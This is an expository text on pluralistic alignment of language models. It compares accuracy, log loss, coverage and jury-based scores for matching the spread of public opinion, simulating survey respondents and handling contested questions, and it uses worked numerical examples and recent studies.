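Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A model has Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable answers, either as a set or combined in one reply.

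Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, compare the three using a made-up question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

| Idea of alignment | What the model does | Score that rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| One answer for everyone | always answers "expand broadly" | accuracy against the modal answer |
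| Distributional pluralism | gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | log loss or Brier score over all residents |
| Steerable pluralism | answers as residents with limited mobility would, when a user asks for that | the same scores over that group only |
| Overton pluralism | explains all three positions in one reply | none of these |

Log loss, the Brier score and the distances all compare the probability a model gives each option with the share of people who choose it. A reply that explains three options isn't one of the options, so these scores can't reward it.

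### When the model knows the group

Suppose a population has two equal-sized groups. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes to a question, 55% of the whole population says yes.

If a model has no information about the respondent, its best report is 55–45, with an expected log loss of 0.688 nats (using natural logarithms). If it is given the respondent's group, it can report 90–10 for one group and 20–80 for the other, with expected log losses of 0.325 and 0.500, or 0.413 on average. The best accuracy, measured against a random respondent, rises from 55% to 85%.

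| Model | Accuracy of top answer | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the group, reports 55–45 | 55% | 0.688 | 0.495 |
| Uses the group, certain of its top answer | 85% | infinite | 0.30 |
| Uses the group, matches its shares | 85% | 0.413 | 0.25 |
| Matches the shares but swaps the groups | 15% | 1.667 | 1.23 |

The reduction of 0.275 nats is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each group's shares to the pooled shares. It would be zero if the groups answered alike, so the score rewards a model for treating groups differently only to the extent that their answers differ.

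Accuracy still favours collapse, but now within each group. A model that answers yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second scores 85%, the highest accuracy possible. It leaves out the 10% of the first group who say no and the 20% of the second who say yes, together 15% of the population. A model that matches each group's shares also scores 85% if the researcher grades its top answers, but 75% if she grades answers drawn at random. Log loss and the Brier score both prefer the matched model.

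A score over the whole population can miss errors within groups. The model that swaps the groups' answers still produces 55% yes overall, so its total variation distance is zero for the population but 0.70 for each group. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar example to argue that researchers should report group results alongside the total.

If we keep narrowing the group, we eventually reach one person. If she has a settled opinion, her *p* is 1 on a single answer, so the matched and collapsed reports are the same and accuracy and log loss no longer conflict. But a description such as "a 45-year-old Republican woman" still covers many people, who may give different answers.

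Models can also change their answers for a group without getting closer to what the group thinks. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions across 13 countries. When Qwen3-235B was told only the user's country, its answers moved by 0.169 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but ended up 0.007 further from that country's answers. GPT-5.4's answers started 0.343 away and moved closer by 0.007 when it was told the user's country, by 0.031 when it played a person from there, and by 0.073 when it predicted how such a person would answer.

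These gains provide little evidence about whether the models capture the spread of opinion within each country. The study's 21,008 responses work out to one per question, country, model and prompt, so the improvement is in finding the typical view. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, because a model that invents differences there is stereotyping.

### One answer for everyone

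Some tasks need a single answer. Sorensen and colleagues give customer support as an example where randomness may be unwelcome. Two customers who ask whether they can return a broken kettle should get the same reply, even if the company's staff would disagree.

Majority labels also remove most accidental mistakes. Suppose everyone would choose A after careful thought, but each labeller ticks B by accident 10% of the time. The majority of five labels is then wrong less than 1% of the time, whereas a model trained with log loss on the individual labels learns to give B a probability of 0.10, even though nobody would choose B after careful thought.

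If 10% of people really believe B, the labels split 90–10 just as they would if the Bs were slips, but the majority label now leaves out a real view. No score can distinguish the two cases from one label per person, but asking the same people again can. If the Bs were slips, about nine in ten of the people who chose B will switch to A, and if they were opinions, most will choose B again. Comparing groups also helps, because random slips don't explain why 90% of one group and 20% of another say yes. A misleadingly worded question could still look like real disagreement on both checks, since the same people might misread it each time.

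Plank describes separating errors from real variation as an open challenge. Researchers who treat all disagreement as noise either take the majority label or drop examples people disagree on. Plank notes that dropping them wastes data and can make the trained model worse.

Majority voting is hardest to defend on moral questions. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) studies a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, and argues that majority labels obscure minority views there. When people vote on whether a photograph shows a cat, they are trying to establish a fact and the minority is probably wrong, but a vote on whether someone treated her sister badly shows only which view is more popular.

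Even when a system has to choose one answer, it needn't be the most common first choice. Sorensen and colleagues propose benchmarks that model a jury, in which each member rates every answer and a stated rule combines the ratings. Suppose the residents in the car-free streets example rate the options like this:

| Residents | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep as is |
|---|---|---|---|
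| 50% | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average rating | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Expanding with exemptions has the best average rating and the best rating from its least satisfied group, although only 30% of residents put it first. Accuracy picks "expand broadly" because it counts only first choices. However, the jury method needs much more data from each person, and it assumes that one person's 0.8 means the same as another's.

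### Mirroring the population

A model that draws its answers from *p* expresses each view with a probability equal to its share of support. Economists and political theorists call this a random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random and adopts her first choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) suggests that models trained only to predict text already work somewhat like this, with each writer's influence proportional to how much text she wrote.

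Random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and gives her answer, has two advantages. Minorities get their preferred answer in proportion to their numbers, and nobody gains by misstating her view, because her answer matters only if the system picks her. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a 1977 result by Gibbard that when people may hold any preferences, only random dictatorships remove the incentive to misstate them.

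Averaging people's preferences has neither advantage. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a proposal to decide how self-driving cars should act in unavoidable accidents by fitting a simple formula to each person's choices and averaging the formulas. Even when everyone answers honestly, the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputed cases, and its share shrinks as the groups' preferences move further apart. When people answer strategically, there is sometimes no stable outcome in which each person settles on one way of answering. Whenever there is one, the majority wins every dispute.

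A developer can't always build a matched model from RLHF data. People in RLHF compare two answers at a time, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that such comparisons don't determine how many people prefer each answer overall. Suppose half of people rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and the first choices are half A and half C. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair still splits 50–50, but the first choices are half B and half C. With more than two options, the developer has to ask people which they would choose from all of them.

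One objection to matching is that each user sees only one sampled answer. If 55% of people would tell a friend about her partner's affair and 45% wouldn't, a matched model would advise about 55% of users to tell her and the rest not to, without showing any of them the other side. In moderation, two people who post the same comment could get opposite decisions.

Random draws can also leave people worse off on average. On the car-free streets question, drawing a resident and following her first choice gives an average rating of 0.62, against 0.82 for always choosing exemptions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that for some sets of preferences, a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total.

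Matching the distribution of people's answers also copies their prejudices. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a distributionally pluralistic model gives common opinions more often even when they are harmful. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) gives the example of anti-Roma discrimination in Europe, which is wrong even though a majority supports it in some areas, and which a model could learn from crowdsourced judgements. The paper calls turning such judgements into moral guidance "populism without democracy", because the people affected can neither take part nor argue back.

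### Describing people or endorsing them

The usual reply is that a matched model describes people's opinions without endorsing them. *A Word on Machine Ethics* was a response to Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgements. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Delphi's developers say that it makes factual claims about people, such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", rather than moral claims, such as "abandoning babies is bad".

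This is a good defence of a model that reports percentages. An answer about what Americans think of gun laws is worse if it leaves out an ugly opinion. But if a user asks whether a landlord may turn away Roma tenants, and the model answers yes because a third of the population would say yes, the user has received advice. Nothing in the reply marks it as a report of other people's opinions.

Both replies can come from the same probabilities, in which case their log loss is the same. So the defence depends on how the developer uses *q*, which the score doesn't measure. Delphi's developers also went beyond pure description by making some allowance for counteracting social bias. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that learning what people believe is a separate task from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

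Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting a distributionally pluralistic model to reasonable answers. This is sensible, but a proper score will penalize the model for leaving out answers that people gave, and log loss will be infinite. A developer who filters views should therefore say which ones she removed and why. If she also wants to claim that the model understands public opinion, she should score the unfiltered probabilities separately.

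Filtering also requires a judgement that surveys can't provide. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that surveys and weighted votes cannot justify conclusions that curtail fundamental rights. By that argument, majority accuracy shouldn't decide such questions, and neither should matched sampling, which would deny a right 30% of the time if 30% of people opposed it.

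### Every reasonable view in one reply

A reply that presents all the reasonable views avoids drawing one arbitrarily, but it needs different measures. Wu and Bodhwani define coverage as the share of people's views that appear in the reply, and validity as the share of views in the reply that people support. If people hold three views, and a reply presents two of them plus one that nobody holds, coverage and validity are both two thirds. Listing every conceivable view would raise coverage to 1 but lower validity.

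Neither measure depends on how many people hold each view. A reply that gives equal space to three positions scores the same whether people split 34–33–33 or 90–5–5, and in the second case it could badly mislead readers about public opinion. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model state how much support each answer has. A researcher could then check the stated percentages with a proper scoring rule and the list of views with coverage and validity.

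A distribution score can make balanced replies look like opinion collapse. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after chat training on 434 contested questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. They drew five answers to each question and had GPT-4 sort them into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Before chat training, the model mostly took one side, and the side varied between answers. After it, the model shifted sharply towards "both" and gave much the same answer each time. Its stances therefore had low entropy, even though each reply contained more views than before.

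Lake and colleagues ran this test on one small model from 2023. A model can also cover both sides of a question without being undecided. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave models medical cases in which values such as patient choice can conflict with others. The models' written reasoning covered the values on both sides well, averaging 0.86 out of 1, but each reply still ended in one recommendation. Coverage doesn't show whether a model would make the same recommendation every time, as models mostly did in Taubenfeld and colleagues' everyday dilemmas.

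The measure also depends on what counts as being represented. One benchmark counts a user as represented if she would feel that the whole reply expresses her view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the criterion to whether the reply contains at least one perspective that matches her view. A reply with one paragraph for gun control and one against it could represent nearly everyone under the revised criterion but almost no one under the original.

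Researchers have tested Overton pluralism less than the other two kinds. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated a pluralistic aim and specified whose answers would define success. Four of these papers tested Overton pluralism, and none of the four tested it separately for countries or groups. None of the 29 checked, for instance, whether the views a model presents as reasonable are the ones that older or religious people find reasonable.

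### Matching every question without matching a person

A model can match the public on each question and still combine the answers in ways that real people rarely do. Suppose 55% of people support both policy X and policy Y, 35% support neither, 5% support only X, and 5% support only Y. Each policy then has 60% support. A simulator that draws the two answers independently will match the 60% on each question, but 48% of its respondents will support exactly one policy, compared with 10% of real people.

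Scoring each question separately can't detect this. The simulator gets an expected log loss of 0.673 on each question, or 1.346 in total, which is the best possible for a model that predicts each answer without using the other. If the researcher scores the pair of answers together, a model that captures the correlation between them gets 0.996. The calculation is the same as in the two-group case, because a person's answer on X is information about her, just as her group is.

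Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found the problem in real models. They compared two ways of making the small model Phi-3 answer 193 World Values Survey questions like members of ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. One was to tell the model in the prompt which group to represent. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3, each trained on Reddit posts by members of one group. OpinionGPT came closer to the real answers for eight of the ten groups.

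Williams and colleagues then measured how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across the groups, and compared these correlations with those in the human data. A perfect match would score 1.

| Source of answers | Match with the human pattern of correlations |
|---|---|
| Two random halves of the human respondents | 0.999 |
| Group named in the prompt | 0.158 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 |
| Human averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 |

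The method that was better on single questions was worse on the relationships between them, and both methods were poor. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, OpinionGPT's figure fell to about zero. These correlations come from the average answers of ten groups, not from individuals, because the models answered each question separately, so no answers belonged to the same simulated person. The study tested only one small model.

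Other studies have found too much correlation between simulated answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites one on simulated philosophers and another in which models answered "too consistently". A model that plays a conservative may give the stock conservative answer to every question, while real conservatives depart from it on some questions. A simulation can have too much or too little correlation between answers even when it matches the share of people who choose each answer on every question.

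*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) shows that a simple method can do well on single-question scores. Among its baselines that use no language model, drawing each answer independently from the real shares of people who gave it scored best on the distribution of answers and worst on correlation.

One remedy is to train and score on whole questionnaires. Ten questions with four options each have more than a million possible combinations of answers, so no survey can estimate the share of people who give each one, and scores based on a distance between distributions are useless. Log loss needs only one completed questionnaire per respondent. It is the sum of the log losses for each answer given the person's earlier answers, and it is lowest on average when the model gives each combination its true probability.

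Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, found that this training has a drawback. They trained models on a European survey of personal values and tested them in countries not in the training data. The table below includes Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently people answer related questions. All figures are errors, so lower is better.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Error in Cronbach's alpha | Divergence on single questions | Divergence on sets of related answers |
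|---|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 0.493 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Each answer given the earlier ones | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| Both, combined | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

Training on earlier answers made the simulated people more coherent but moved the share giving each answer away from the real one. The combined method used one model to estimate the shares and another to generate complete questionnaires. It then picked some questionnaires more often than others until the shares matched these estimates, without changing any individual answer. It had the lowest error on both Cronbach's alpha and sets of answers in all 12 test settings.

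Asking a model for each answer given the others doesn't guarantee consistent predictions either. If 90% of people who support X also support Y, but only 10% of people who oppose X do, then knowing someone's view on Y must also help predict their view on X. A model that predicts each answer separately can break this rule, and then no population fits its predictions. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) applies this concern to simulated surveys, where asking about X before Y could produce a different population from asking about Y before X.

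### Choosing a score for the use

For survey simulation, the target is the answers people would have given, including prejudiced ones. If a researcher needs only the headline percentages, log loss or squared distance on each question is enough. If she plans to compare groups, she should compute the score within each group. If she plans to sort respondents into types or study how opinions go together, she should score whole questionnaires. Accuracy would reward a simulation that leaves out minority opinions.

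For advice on contested questions, neither accuracy nor matching the distribution of public opinion is a good target, because a user who wants help thinking doesn't need the most popular opinion or a randomly chosen one. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has argued that the distribution of public opinion is itself "neutral". They propose asking people on each side whether they approve of a reply. The best reply is one that both sides approve of about equally, and where no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's.

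To test this, they collected default replies from five model families to 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts on 20 divisive US issues, and 7,434 Americans rated them. GPT-5.4 also wrote replies that argued for one side, and balanced replies that gave each side a short paragraph and acknowledged that reasonable people disagree. The balanced replies most often did best. Approval of them differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% lower than approval of replies that took the rater's own side. For every family except Grok, liberals liked the default replies more than conservatives did.

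This is good evidence that people who disagree about an issue can agree about a reply. However, approval doesn't show that a reply is true. Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. On factual questions, the reply should be correct regardless of who approves of it, so accuracy against a verified answer is the right score.

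A system that decides whether to remove content needs one consistent outcome, but it should base that outcome on probabilities that match how readers' judgements are split. The developer can train and test the model with a proper score on individual readers' judgements, then set the removal threshold according to how bad she considers each kind of mistake.

The developer also has to decide whose judgements count. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an online community could base its moderation on a jury that includes members who face extra harassment. Suppose 90% of the people a comment targets find it toxic, and 20% of everyone else do. If the jury has equal numbers from each group, 55% of it will find the comment toxic. If three quarters of the jury come from the targeted group, 72.5% will. A site that removes comments when at least 60% of the jury find them toxic would keep this one with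 the first jury and remove it with the second. The developer can use a proper score to check the model's estimate for either jury, but not to choose between the juries.
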